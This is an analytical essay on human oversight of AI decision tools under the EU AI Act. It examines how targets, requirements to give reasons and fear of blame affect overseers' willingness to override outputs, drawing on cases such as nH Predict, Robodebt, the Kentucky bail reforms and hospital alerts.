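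Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minneapolis in November 2023, in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. Pennic (2023) reports that they allege the company instructed employees not to deviate from nH Predict's predictions, and that the tool has an error rate of 90%. The 90% figure is weak evidence because it rests on the claim that over 90% of appealed denials were reversed. Few patients appeal, and those who do probably have better cases than most. Insurers may also reverse a denial to avoid a hearing. KFF Health News describes a patient who lost two appeals before his insurer agreed to pay, just before the third began.

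A naviHealth spokesperson told KFF Health News that the company does not use the algorithm to make coverage decisions, and UnitedHealth calls the lawsuit unjustified, according to the encyclopedia article *nH Predict*. *AI-Driven Insurance Denials* (Nedrow, 2026) cites a Guardian investigation and reports that the tool recommends when patients should be discharged. The two accounts are compatible, because an employer can hold staff to an algorithm's recommendations even if the algorithm does not make the decisions.

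In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue. The contract claim depends partly on whether UnitedHealth kept its promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations are true.

The AI Act does not govern an American insurer's decisions about American patients, but the difference between the allegation and the reported target would matter under Article 26(2). An instruction never to deviate would remove the right to depart from the AI's output, so it would be a breach on either reading of "authority". A 1% target leaves the formal right in place but would be a breach on the broad reading, because a reasonable case manager would hesitate to depart from the AI's output even when that was warranted.

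### A target on volume: the caseworker's day

A volume target can be harder to recognise as a problem because it applies equally to every case. Suppose the caseworker in the employment agency must complete 40 claims a day, and accepting a recommendation takes 8 minutes while departing from it takes 30. The extra time goes on rereading the file, perhaps telephoning the applicant, and recording the new decision. Accepting all 40 recommendations takes 5 hours and 20 minutes, which is exactly how long the agency has set aside for claims.

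If 5% of the recommendations are wrong, the caseworker should depart from two a day. The other 38 take 304 minutes and the two departures take 60, which makes 364 minutes, or 44 more than the agency has allowed.

| The caseworker's day | Minutes needed for 40 claims | Claims finished in 320 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts all 40 recommendations | 320 | 40 |
| Departs from 2 | 364 | 34.5 |
| Departs from 2, and checks 4 others for 10 extra minutes before accepting them | 404 | 29.5 |

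Each departure takes 22 minutes longer than an acceptance, enough time to accept almost three other recommendations. A caseworker who makes both departures and goes home on time misses the target by five or six claims. One who stays to finish works 44 minutes unpaid. That adds up to about 161 hours over 220 working days, or 20 eight-hour days. The caseworker could instead spend less than seven minutes on each of the other 38 claims, but would be more likely to overlook a wrong refusal.

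The last row of the table includes time that override figures miss, when a conscientious caseworker looks closely at a claim and concludes that the system was right. If the agency allowed extra time only for completed overrides, these checks would still count against the caseworker, who might be tempted to override a doubtful claim to recover the time. It would be better to base the target on the average time claims take when people check them properly. With two departures in every 40 claims and no further checks, the average is 9.1 minutes, so a realistic target would be 35 claims a day. Allowing for the four extra checks would lower the target to about 31 or 32.

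Time pressure also affects what overseers notice. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU institutions' use of personal data, cites aviation research that found people are more prone to automation bias under time pressure. They may not look for evidence against the computer's answer at all. A caseworker with too little time may therefore never consider whether an override is worth the trouble.

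Volume targets can still be legitimate. If every caseworker took as long as they liked, other applicants would wait longer for money they need. An agency that cannot hire more staff has to weigh those delays against the errors its caseworkers would catch with more time. But it can only weigh them honestly if its targets allow for the time caseworkers need to depart from AI outputs.

### What Robodebt shows about targets

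Robodebt was an Australian government scheme, begun in 2015, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It used income averaging, not AI. The computer took the annual income that employers had reported to the tax office and spread it evenly over the year's fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If they had properly claimed benefits while out of work, the calculation could show a debt that did not exist.

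The government stopped raising debts solely on this basis in November 2019. It later agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people, according to the official inquiry's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

The inquiry, a Royal Commission, concluded that departmental staff were under great pressure when the online system started in 2016, and that a continued focus on "savings and numbers" ruled out stopping, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Karen Harfield, a senior manager, testified that senior staff resisted an overhaul because the government's budget targets required more interventions, as The Canberra Times reported. The findings and testimony concern targets for the scheme as a whole, not quotas for individual officers.

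The commission found that frontline staff faced heavier workloads, pressure from a change in culture, and falling morale. It cautioned that the staff who gave evidence might not be typical. The Attorney-General's Department's summary of this chapter does not mention individual targets. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including better ways for frontline staff to give feedback, but none on staff targets.

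The claims about individual quotas come mainly from former contract workers. In YourLifeChoices' *Robo-debt whistleblowers lift the lid on the controversial scheme*, one says that managers demanded three finalised reviews a day and 15 a week, and used daily meetings to name people who had fallen behind. Another says that people who missed their targets were "performance managed out". The department denied that staff had to finalise a set number of reviews each week. Crikey (2019) later found a recruitment agency's advertisement for welfare assessors who could meet "daily KPI's and targets". The agency would not confirm that the job was with the department, but the text nearly matched another of the agency's advertisements that named the department.

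The former workers also disagreed about what managers counted. One spoke of 15 *debts raised* a week, while others spoke of reviews *finalised*. An officer who found that someone owed nothing would still get credit for a finalised review, and would lose only the time it took. But if managers counted debts, the officer would get no credit for clearing the person, much as a naviHealth case manager would score worse for extending a stay.

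One former officer described how such pressure might work. She took doubtful cases to her team leader, but believed that colleagues let them through because they needed the job. Her account is plausible, but it is one person's impression.

EDPS goes further than the commission's published findings on staff. It describes performance targets that put the number of debt notices ahead of their accuracy, and infers that these targets made human oversight ineffective. The allegations support that inference, but Robodebt is an imperfect example of overseers losing their freedom to depart from a system's outputs. The scheme's designers wanted to keep officials out of the process as far as possible, so many early cases had no overseer for a target to influence. The government did not add a manual step before averaging until early 2017.

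Officers also could not have fixed the scheme's basic fault by departing from its outputs in individual cases. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, saw that the process did not gather the information needed to calculate debts properly. She told her supervisor, more senior managers and eventually the head of the department, who, the commission found, failed to engage with her concerns. More time per case would have helped officers who wanted to look for payslips, but only senior officials and ministers could have ended the averaging.

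In an older European example of the same problem, the EDPS lists excessive workloads among the obstacles that kept Polish employment counsellors from intervening effectively in the profiling system. The closest recent example is the Dutch data protection authority's 2025 letter to the tax administration, which deals with time pressure in general, not with a particular quota.

### Does measuring overrides help?

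An organisation that does not record departures cannot tell whether a new target has reduced them. Suppose the override rate in the employment agency fell from 5% to 1% in the month after managers raised the daily target from 35 claims to 40. If the software was the same and the applicants were similar, the higher target would be the most likely cause. Measuring the rate is useful because such a drop prompts someone to look at the files.

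Problems arise when managers turn the measurement into a minimum or a maximum. Because the number of errors varies from day to day, even a well-chosen minimum can encourage needless overrides, and even a well-chosen maximum can discourage warranted ones. Suppose that each of the caseworker's 40 daily recommendations has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and that the caseworker spots every error. The average is two errors a day. On about 32% of days there will be three or more, so a limit of two overrides would leave at least one known error in place. On about 40% of days there will be fewer than two, so a minimum of two would require at least one unjustified override.

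Measuring over several months would smooth out most of this variation, but it would not help if the error rate itself changed, for example after a software update. Managers could reduce the harm by looking only at rates for whole teams and keeping those rates out of individual appraisals. They would also have to tell staff that they were doing this.

### Authority or support?

A shortage of time fits more naturally under "necessary support" than under "necessary authority". A caseworker with too many claims may lack the time to override an output even when managers would accept the override.

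A target on departures from the AI's output is a matter of authority. More working time would not have helped the naviHealth case managers much, because their target counted the extra days of care no matter how carefully they had made the decision. A volume target can also become a matter of authority if managers enforce it without asking why someone fell short. A caseworker who explains that two claims needed an override, and is still warned for finishing only 35, has in effect been warned for the overrides.

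EDPS makes a similar distinction. It lists sufficient time for review as one organisational measure, and freedom from fear of consequences for overriding as part of another. It discusses Robodebt under a separate heading, overseers' intentions, reasoning that targets had turned staff away from protecting claimants. The paper expressly offers no legal interpretation, so it cannot settle how to read Article 26(2). It does show that a single target can affect an overseer's time, freedom and motives at once.

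For most deployers, calling the problem a lack of authority or a lack of support makes little difference to whether they comply, because Article 26(2) requires both and a breach of either can lead to the same fine. The distinction matters more for the remedy. An agency can fix a lack of support by adding staff or lowering the target, but fixing a lack of authority requires managers to stop penalising overseers who depart from the AI's output.

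It could also matter for the two-person check on biometric identifications. Article 14(5) requires the two people to have authority but does not mention support. If a police force gave each of them only a few seconds per match, a lawyer relying on that provision alone would have to argue that people without time to disagree lack the authority to do so. The lawyer could avoid having to argue this by also relying on Article 26(2), if the force had assigned the two people to oversee the system.

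## Does having to give reasons for a departure discourage it?

Many systems let a user accept an output with one click but ask for a written explanation to reject it. The Polish profiling software did this, and so does the override form in the caseworker example. Such a form makes rejecting an output more work than accepting it, even if the deployer has no wish to discourage departures. The deployer may think that a decision against the system needs explaining, while a decision to follow it does not.

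### The British immigration tool

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which migrants' cases officials should act on next. The campaign group Privacy International spent a year requesting documents about it under freedom of information law. The group's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must give an explanation if they reject a recommendation, but not if they accept it. They also have less time to change an acceptance than a rejection.

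In November 2024, the Guardian described the steps in more detail, based on the training manuals. To reject a recommendation about returning someone to their home country, an official had to tick boxes for the reasons and write an explanation. To accept it, the official pressed one button and confirmed that they had updated the case on other Home Office systems. The required length of the explanation is unclear, and a sentence may have been enough.

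The Home Office's reply appears in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), which settled a dispute over how much of the documents the department could withhold. The Home Office said it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject a recommendation if the action is inappropriate. It added that accepting a recommendation has no effect until someone enters the action in the main casework system.

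That last point weakens the criticism a little, because if accepting a recommendation creates work in another system, rejecting it may be quicker overall, even with the explanation. But officials would have to enter the action however they chose the case, whereas they write the explanation only because they disagree with the tool. The lack of a target for rejections also doesn't address Privacy International's concern that backlogs and general casework targets push officials towards the easier choice.

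The ICO accepted the Home Office's description of the tool, but it was deciding a question about secrecy and did not test how freely officials reject recommendations. Without figures on how often officials reject them and how often they should, nobody can tell whether having to explain a rejection deters them. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, filed with the ICO in August 2025, challenges how IPIC and a second tool process migrants' data. The AI Act does not apply in Britain, and it might not cover IPIC anyway, since the Home Office says the tool follows set rules and is not trained.

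### What happened in Kentucky

In June 2011, the US state of Kentucky began requiring judges to consider risk scores when setting bail, which had previously been optional. The same law made release without a financial bond the default for defendants with a low or moderate score. Judges could depart from the default but had to give a reason, according to Alex Albright's slides for *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*.

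The Intercept (2020) reports on a 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson. In the months after the change, the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared because judges were returning to their old habits.

The law still required a reason in 2016, so the rule did not stop judges from departing from the default. It may have discouraged some departures, but the study cannot show this because the compulsory scores, the default and the reasons rule were all introduced at the same time. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), who compared Kentucky with Virginia, stress that the effects of such tools depend on how judges use them. Judges are also unusually hard to deter by requiring reasons, because giving reasons is a routine part of their job and no manager counts their departures.

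Departures in Kentucky also tended to harm the defendant, who had to find bail money or stay in jail. At the employment agency, overriding the system's refusal helps the claimant, while accepting it harms them. A duty to explain departures protects the Kentucky defendant but makes it harder for the agency to pay someone a benefit they are entitled to.

### Drug alerts and experiments

Hospitals have much more experience with overrides than courts do. Their prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous combinations of drugs. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of warnings, partly because the software raises so many alerts about minor risks.

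Two randomised trials that Brian Strom and colleagues published in 2010 come closest to isolating the effect of making departure harder. Each involved nearly 2,000 clinicians. In the first, some clinicians had to answer an alert about a risky order before they could continue, while others could ignore the alert. Clinicians dropped the order after 25% of the alerts that required an answer and 28% of the others, so requiring an answer made no detectable difference. In the second trial, the software almost completely blocked the risky order for one group. Those clinicians dropped the order 57% of the time, compared with 14% in the control group, but the researchers stopped the trial early because four patients had waited too long for drugs they needed.

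A small obstacle may therefore have no effect, and a large one can prevent warranted departures as well as unwarranted ones. Neither trial tested a requirement to explain a departure in writing. Such a requirement demands more thought than answering an alert but is a much weaker measure than blocking an order.

People who must give reasons can also treat the requirement as a formality. Amy Grizzle and colleagues (2007) studied overrides at American veterans' hospitals, where doctors had to enter a reason for overriding a critical alert. In 53% of cases the entry gave no real reason, and only 20% of entries were useful to the pharmacists who checked the orders. Doctors could override alerts without explaining themselves, which suggests that the requirement deterred few of them and gave the hospitals little information.

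Other research examines the effect of being answerable for a decision, which is different from having to fill in a form. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with a computer aid that sometimes failed. Students who expected to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance missed fewer events that the aid had failed to report and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. But they were answerable for both kinds of mistake, so the results don't support questioning only those who disagree with the computer.

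*Think Before You Accept* (2026) isolates the effect of having to write reasons. In this experiment, each student accepted or rejected eight AI suggestions for improving a piece of text. One group of 64 wrote a brief justification for every choice, and another group of 65 only made the choices. Students were assigned to the groups at random, so a difference between the groups can be attributed to the justifications. To test a form that requires reasons only for overrides, researchers would need a third group that justified only its rejections, and participants who had a workload and a manager.

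The evidence that requiring reasons only for departures deters warranted ones is mostly indirect. The Polish counsellors had to justify changes and made very few, but they also faced a warning message and a ministry that could inspect their reasons. A form that takes real time to complete, or that a manager will read critically, probably has some deterrent effect. A one-line explanation that nobody uses against the writer may have almost none.

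### The case for written reasons

Discouraging some departures may be useful, because people often depart from correct outputs. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested ways to present AI advice that draws on several types of data. The advice was correct in 75% of trials, and participants who overrode it were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Changing the presentation reduced harmful overrides from about 24% of all trials to 17%. Corrective overrides fell from 10.9% to 8.9%, which was not a statistically significant change. The experiment did not test written reasons, but it shows that a deployer may be able to reduce bad departures without losing many good ones. Having to write down a reason might have a similar effect on an overseer who is acting on a hunch.

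Written reasons also help the people whom the decision affects. If the system recommends a jobseeker for a benefit and a caseworker refuses it, the jobseeker can hardly challenge the refusal without knowing the reason. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on a high-risk system and that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In many of these cases the overseer will have *followed* an unfavourable output, and an agency that collects reasons only for departures will have no record of why the overseer did so.

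Reasons for overrides give the deployer information about the system. If eight caseworkers separately note that it ignored a letter from an employer, the agency knows what to report to the provider. The number of overrides alone would not reveal this common cause.

Recording reasons also benefits the overseer. A claim that the caseworker approved against the system's advice may turn out two years later to have been fraudulent. A note written at the time, recording that the file contained a plausible letter, is the best evidence that the departure was reasonable given the information available. The note helps only if the employer is willing to judge the decision on that information, but without it the caseworker has to rely on memory.

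### What the Act requires deployers to log

The Act's record-keeping rules require much less than an explanation. Article 12 requires providers to build high-risk systems that can automatically record events throughout their lifetime. These events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use. An override is arguably such an event, since a sudden rise in overrides may be the first sign of a malfunction. Recording that an override happened would be enough for this purpose.

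Article 12 is more specific about remote biometric identification. The log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and which two people verified the match. It does not have to record why they confirmed or rejected it.

Article 26(6), as reproduced by the European Commission, requires deployers to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks keep the logs with their other regulatory records. A caseworker's typed explanation is not an automatic log, even if the software stores it in the same place. Six months may also be too short to protect an overseer whose decision is questioned years later.

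The legislators said explicitly when people must document their use of a system. For example, Article 26(10) requires police to document each use of a system that identifies people after the event from recorded images or other biometric data. They must do this whether or not they agreed with the result.

Articles 12 and 26(6) therefore do not require a deployer to ask for a long written explanation after each departure. A deployer that does so has made an organisational choice, which it must reconcile with Article 26(2). Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, which includes a compliance checklist they developed with staff of an Italian bank. In the checklist, they describe meeting the Act's technical requirements as only "a first level of conformity", because full compliance also depends on an organisation's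 procedures.

### Four ways to collect reasons

The employment agency could ask caseworkers for written reasons only when they depart from a recommendation, or for every decision. It could instead have them pick a short code, such as "file complete" or "new evidence", from a menu for every decision. A fourth option is to have caseworkers explain a random sample of their decisions and have a colleague reread those files.

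The table applies each design to a caseworker who decides 40 claims a day and departs from two of the recommendations. The assumptions are that a written reason takes three minutes, a code takes 15 seconds, the sample is 5% of all decisions, and the colleague needs 15 minutes per file.

| Design | Staff time per day | Extra time for departing | Information for the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons for departures only | 6 minutes | 3 minutes | Detail on 2 departures, nothing on 38 acceptances |
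| Written reasons for every decision | 120 minutes | None | Detail on 40 decisions, much of it probably formulaic |
| A code for every decision | 10 minutes | None | A category for 40 decisions, with little detail |
| Review of a random sample | 36 minutes | None | Detail on 2 decisions, with an independent check |

The third column matters most for the freedom to depart. In the earlier model of the overseer's choice, a form required only for departures adds a burden *k* to departing, which raises the threshold for overriding. If the overseer has to spend the same effort *r* on a reason either way, the expected loss is *r* + (1 − *p*)*d* from departing and *r* + *pf* from following. The *r* cancels out, so the threshold is the same as with no form.

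If equal treatment means that everyone has to write full reasons, the writing takes two hours, more than a third of the time the agency allows for claims. Caseworkers would soon paste in a standard sentence. Codes would save most of that time, but the menu has to be designed carefully. The Polish questionnaire had no entry for homelessness, and a menu without a code for "the recommendation does not fit this person" would cause similar trouble. Accepting the recommendation would also become easier than departing from it again if the software filled in the code for accepting and left the caseworker to search for the others.

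Sampled review is the only one of the four that can reliably uncover wrong acceptances, because somebody else reads the file. But it covers few departures. With two departures among 40 claims a day, a 5% random sample would include about one departure every ten working days. The agency could sample departures more heavily, but then caseworkers who disagreed with the AI would again face more scrutiny.

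On the narrow reading of "necessary authority", all four designs are lawful, because the caseworker can still override the system in every case. The agency could therefore choose the cheapest design, which requires written reasons only for departures. That design might not be lawful if a manager also had to approve the reasons.

On the broad reading, sampled review fits best, ideally with a code recorded for every decision so that the agency can see patterns among the departures. A short form for departures alone would still be acceptable, but a long one that a manager routinely sends back might not be. The agency would still have to explain refusals to claimants where the law requires it. It could require caseworkers to write full reasons for every refusal, whether or not the system recommended refusing.

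## Does fear of blame keep overseers with the system?

A mistaken override is easier to blame on somebody than a mistake made on the system's advice, because an override leaves a record of who made it. If the caseworker in the employment agency grants a claim against the system's advice and the claim turns out to be fraudulent, the file shows who made the mistake. A colleague who wrongly refuses a claim on the system's advice can point to the recommendation, even though the refusal may do more harm.

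Fear of blame, like the time or paperwork involved, can discourage overseers from departing from an AI output. This is separate from the question of who should be liable for harm caused by AI, since a caseworker may dread a reprimand even if only the agency would have to pay compensation. The EDPS notes that operators may refrain from overriding a system because they fear the consequences, particularly if the system later proves to have been right.

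Some mistakes are also easier to discover than others. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that a bail judge's mistake becomes visible only if the judge releases someone who then offends or fails to appear in court. Similarly, an audit may uncover a wrongly paid benefit, but a wrongful refusal usually stays hidden unless the claimant appeals. Fear of blame should therefore deter caseworkers more from overriding a recommendation to refuse than a recommendation to pay.

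### Bail judges in Kentucky

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used Kentucky's 2011 bail law to test whether a recommendation changes decisions even when it contains no new information. The study analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Throughout that period the state used the same tool, which scored each defendant from 0 to 24, and an official told the judge by phone whether the risk was low, moderate or high. From June 2011, the law recommended release without money bail for defendants with scores up to 13, and made no recommendation for the rest.

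Albright's model assumes that judges weigh how each decision might harm their reputation. Suppose that setting money bail lands the defendant in jail half the time, that jailing someone does 1 unit of harm to the judge's reputation, and that a release that ends in misconduct does 5. Setting bail then does 0.5 units of harm on average, so release is better for the judge's reputation only if the chance of misconduct is below 10%. If the recommendation lowers the judge's blame for misconduct, reducing the harm from 5 units to 3, the limit rises to about 17%, and the judge releases more people despite having learned nothing new about them.

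Albright first compared low- and moderate-risk cases, which had a recommendation, with high-risk cases, which did not, before and after the law. Release without money bail started at about 31% in the cases with a recommendation and rose by 15 percentage points relative to the cases without one. Albright then looked only at cases near the cut-off. Defendants just below it were 6.5 points more likely than those just above it to be released this way before the law and 12.7 points more likely afterwards, so the estimated effect of the recommendation was 6.2 points.

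However, the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which Albright estimates they had previously done in only about 80% of cases. Allowing for this, the effect is between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Only 16% of defendants just above the cut-off got this kind of release, so this is an increase of 30–40%. Judges also became more lenient towards people with no risk factors who faced only misdemeanour charges, although they can hardly have learned anything new from the label "low risk".

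The study did not measure blame. Albright infers its role because decisions changed when the predictions had not. Judges may also have complied out of respect for the legislature's wishes or to avoid giving a reason for departing, though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. The effect may not have lasted, because much of the overall rise in releases had faded by 2016.

The Kentucky recommendation also favoured leniency, so judges who released people could point to it if they were blamed. The Kentucky case therefore does not show what happens when a judge releases someone against advice to detain, which is closer to a caseworker overriding a refusal. Albright has only anecdotes about that situation. In one, a man released on low bail committed a killing, and a Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for removal, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

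### Caseworkers in Fribourg

*Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) reports a field experiment that comes closer to the employment agency, with 3,183 jobseekers and 86 caseworkers in the Swiss canton of Fribourg. An algorithm predicted how long each newly registered jobseeker would be out of work, and caseworkers saw the prediction in a randomly chosen half of their cases.

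The canton wanted to give more help to people at risk of long unemployment, but the predictions led caseworkers to put more effort into people the algorithm expected to find work quickly. These jobseekers were more likely to get a second meeting within a month, and they left unemployment sooner. Caseworkers who saw no prediction did not favour the people they themselves expected to find work soon.

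Arni and Körtner explain the result by fear of blame, though this explanation, too, is inferred from behaviour. If the algorithm predicted a short spell of unemployment and the person is still out of work months later, a supervisor may suspect that the caseworker did too little. The caseworker does not have to justify a long spell that the algorithm predicted.

The algorithm made no recommendations, so the caseworkers had nothing to override. The study is still a warning for deployers, because the prediction seems to have exposed caseworkers to blame instead of shielding them from it. An agency that lets managers compare each caseworker's results with the system's predictions may distort the work even if it never penalises an override.

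### How people judge doctors who reject AI advice

Several experiments have asked members of the public to judge a doctor who used AI and harmed a patient. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited 2,000 American adults for *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021) and analysed the answers of about 1,350 who passed their checks. Each participant read about a cancer patient for whom an AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug or one five times higher. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

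In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The German doctors' ratings matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table shows the average ratings by the dose the doctor gave.

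| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 | German adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

In the 2020 sample, a doctor who gave either dose scored 1.22 points lower if the AI had recommended the other one. In 2023 the difference among American adults was only 0.42 points, though the wording of the question had also changed. The differences in the German samples are in the same direction, but not all are statistically significant.

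Following the AI did not completely protect doctors from blame. Americans in both samples judged a doctor more harshly for accepting advice to depart from standard care than for accepting advice to follow it. But a doctor who rejected the unusual advice and gave the standard dose was judged no less harshly. In every sample, doctors who departed from both the AI's advice and standard care received the worst ratings.

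The patient always came to harm in these experiments, so every rejection was a mistake. A doctor who rejects bad advice may prevent the harm, leaving nothing to blame anyone for. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor who is confident that the advice is dangerous may still be safer rejecting it.

Radiologists seem to face a similar problem when they see nothing wrong on a scan but the AI does. Michael Bernstein and colleagues presented malpractice cases to more than 1,300 people, who tended to blame a radiologist more for missing an abnormality if AI had found it. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein warns that missing something the AI found could be worse for radiologists than missing it without AI.

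In a follow-up study published in March 2026, mock jurors considered a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged, and the patient suffered permanent injury after treatment with a clot-dissolving drug (AJMC, *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*, 2026). Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of jurors found the radiologist at fault when the scan had been read once, compared with 53% when it had been read twice. The radiologist was equally wrong in both versions, so jurors evidently gave some weight to evidence of care.

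### Evidence that following the system gives no cover

Experiments about blame for a judge's decision have produced a different result. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (2024), described a judge who put a repeat drunk driver on probation, after which the driver killed a pedestrian. In two American samples totalling about 2,750 participants, people blamed the judge about 9% more if an algorithm had recommended probation, and about 6% more if it had recommended prison, than if the judge had decided alone. Both effects were small, and neither appeared in a third sample.

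Agreeing with the algorithm thus did not protect judges from blame, and they were blamed no more for disagreeing with it than for disagreeing with a probation officer. Some participants seemed to think that a judge who followed the algorithm had given up the duty to decide. Participants who trusted experts more tended to be harsher on a judge who rejected the algorithm's advice.

Following a system's advice may also protect an overseer from blame slightly less than following a colleague's would. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people judging someone who had followed selfish advice gave the adviser an average responsibility score of 37.8 if it was human and 35.7 if it was an AI. The difference did not extend to how severely they punished the person who followed the advice.

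Concern about appearances can even push people away from AI. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants classified images over 50 rounds with AI recommendations. They used the AI less and performed worse if they had reason to worry about how others saw their reliance on it, although their pay depended only on accuracy. Overseers might therefore override AI outputs too often in a profession that looks down on people who rely on a computer.

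These results suggest that the public does not always blame people more for departing from AI outputs. But an overseer's decision depends on the blame they *expect*, often from a manager rather than a juror. If judges in Kentucky believed the recommendation protected them from blame, it could have influenced their decisions even if it would not have reduced the blame from voters.

### Nurses who expected discipline

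An algorithm alerted Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, that a patient might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She was sure the algorithm had failed to allow for the patient's leukaemia. Beebe said she needed a doctor's approval to override the alert and could face discipline if she was wrong, according to *Nurses vs. AI*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of a 2023 Wall Street Journal report. She took the patient's blood despite the risk of infection, and the test was negative.

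The hospital gave a different account, saying that the protocol was only a recommendation and that it would discipline a nurse over an override only if the decision was "blatantly against standards of care". If so, the hospital could have removed much of the nurse's fear by making the rule clear, though that would not have been enough if Beebe was right about how managers applied it.

Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, refused to give an elderly patient the intravenous fluids that his charge nurse told him to give after a sepsis alert. He had seen a dialysis catheter and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that his objection came across as defiance until a doctor overheard and ordered a different treatment. Without the doctor, Hart would have had to choose between giving a treatment he thought dangerous and continuing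 to refuse, which his colleagues might have held against him.

These accounts show that some nurses expect blame, but not how many. Becker's Hospital Review also cites a union survey of 1,042 nurses, in which 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interest. Of these, 17% could override the algorithm, 31% could not, and 34% needed permission. The union campaigns on AI, and the question was more about formal permission than fear. In the 20 interviews covered by *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, three people worried about the legal implications of not following an AI recommendation, and two others thought AI could help them justify their decisions.

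### What a deployer can do about blame

An employer controls its own discipline and appraisals, though not what jurors or newspapers say. It can promise no-fault review, under which an overseer who departs from an output in good faith will not be punished if the departure proves mistaken. EU aviation law takes a similar approach to safety incidents. Regulation 376/2014 describes a "just culture" in which front-line staff are not punished for decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but gross negligence and wilful violations are not tolerated.

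At the employment agency, a reviewer might examine a claim that the caseworker approved against the system's advice and that later proved fraudulent. The reviewer would ask whether the caseworker had read the file, had a reason related to the claim, and made a decision that a competent colleague could have made. Ideally the reviewer would not know how the claim turned out, because people tend to judge a decision more harshly once they know it ended badly. If the former employer's letter looked genuine at the time, the agency would use the case to teach staff about forged letters and keep it out of the caseworker's appraisal.

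No-fault review does little good if the agency examines only departures. Suppose two caseworkers each decide 8,800 claims a year, and the system is wrong in 5% of them, or 440. One caseworker accepts every recommendation, including the 440 wrong ones. The other departs from 440 recommendations and is right four times out of five, which corrects 352 errors, leaves 88 and adds 88 new ones. The second caseworker makes 176 wrong decisions, compared with 440 for the first, but an agency that reviews only departures will find 88 mistakes by the second and none by the first.

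Equal scrutiny means asking the same questions about a wrong decision whether or not the system recommended it. When a claimant wins an appeal against a refusal the system recommended, the agency should ask why the caseworker accepted the recommendation, just as it would ask about a mistaken override. The agency should also pay particular attention to a sample of the refusals caseworkers accepted, because wrongful refusals are the errors least likely to surface on their own.

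In difficult cases, two caseworkers could read the file and record a joint decision, so that neither carries the blame alone. The agency should choose these cases for their difficulty, for example because the documents conflict, and not because someone wants to override the system. Otherwise it would create another approval rule for overrides. Each caseworker may also rely on the other to read the file properly.

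Passing hard cases to one person can concentrate blame on that person. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) asked clinicians who would be responsible if an AI agent's prescription harmed a patient. They generally held organisations more responsible than individuals, but not when the agent had referred the case to a clinician for review. A caseworker who receives only the claims that the system flags as doubtful will probably make more mistakes than colleagues, and the agency should take that into account.

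### Accountability for careless or biased departures

A manager might reply that overseers ought to feel some fear of departing from the system's output. In the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, most judges made the results worse when they overrode the algorithm. If overseers never had to answer for a departure, some would act on hunches or prejudice and harm the people affected.

Overseers should be held responsible for how carefully they decide, including when they agree with the system. The flight-simulator study by Skitka and colleagues supports this, because students who had to answer for their accuracy made fewer mistakes. Fear of a public outcry is a poorer incentive. Albright cites another finding from the bail research that judges became harsher after police arrested a local defendant for a violent crime, even though the arrest was unrelated to the people in front of them.

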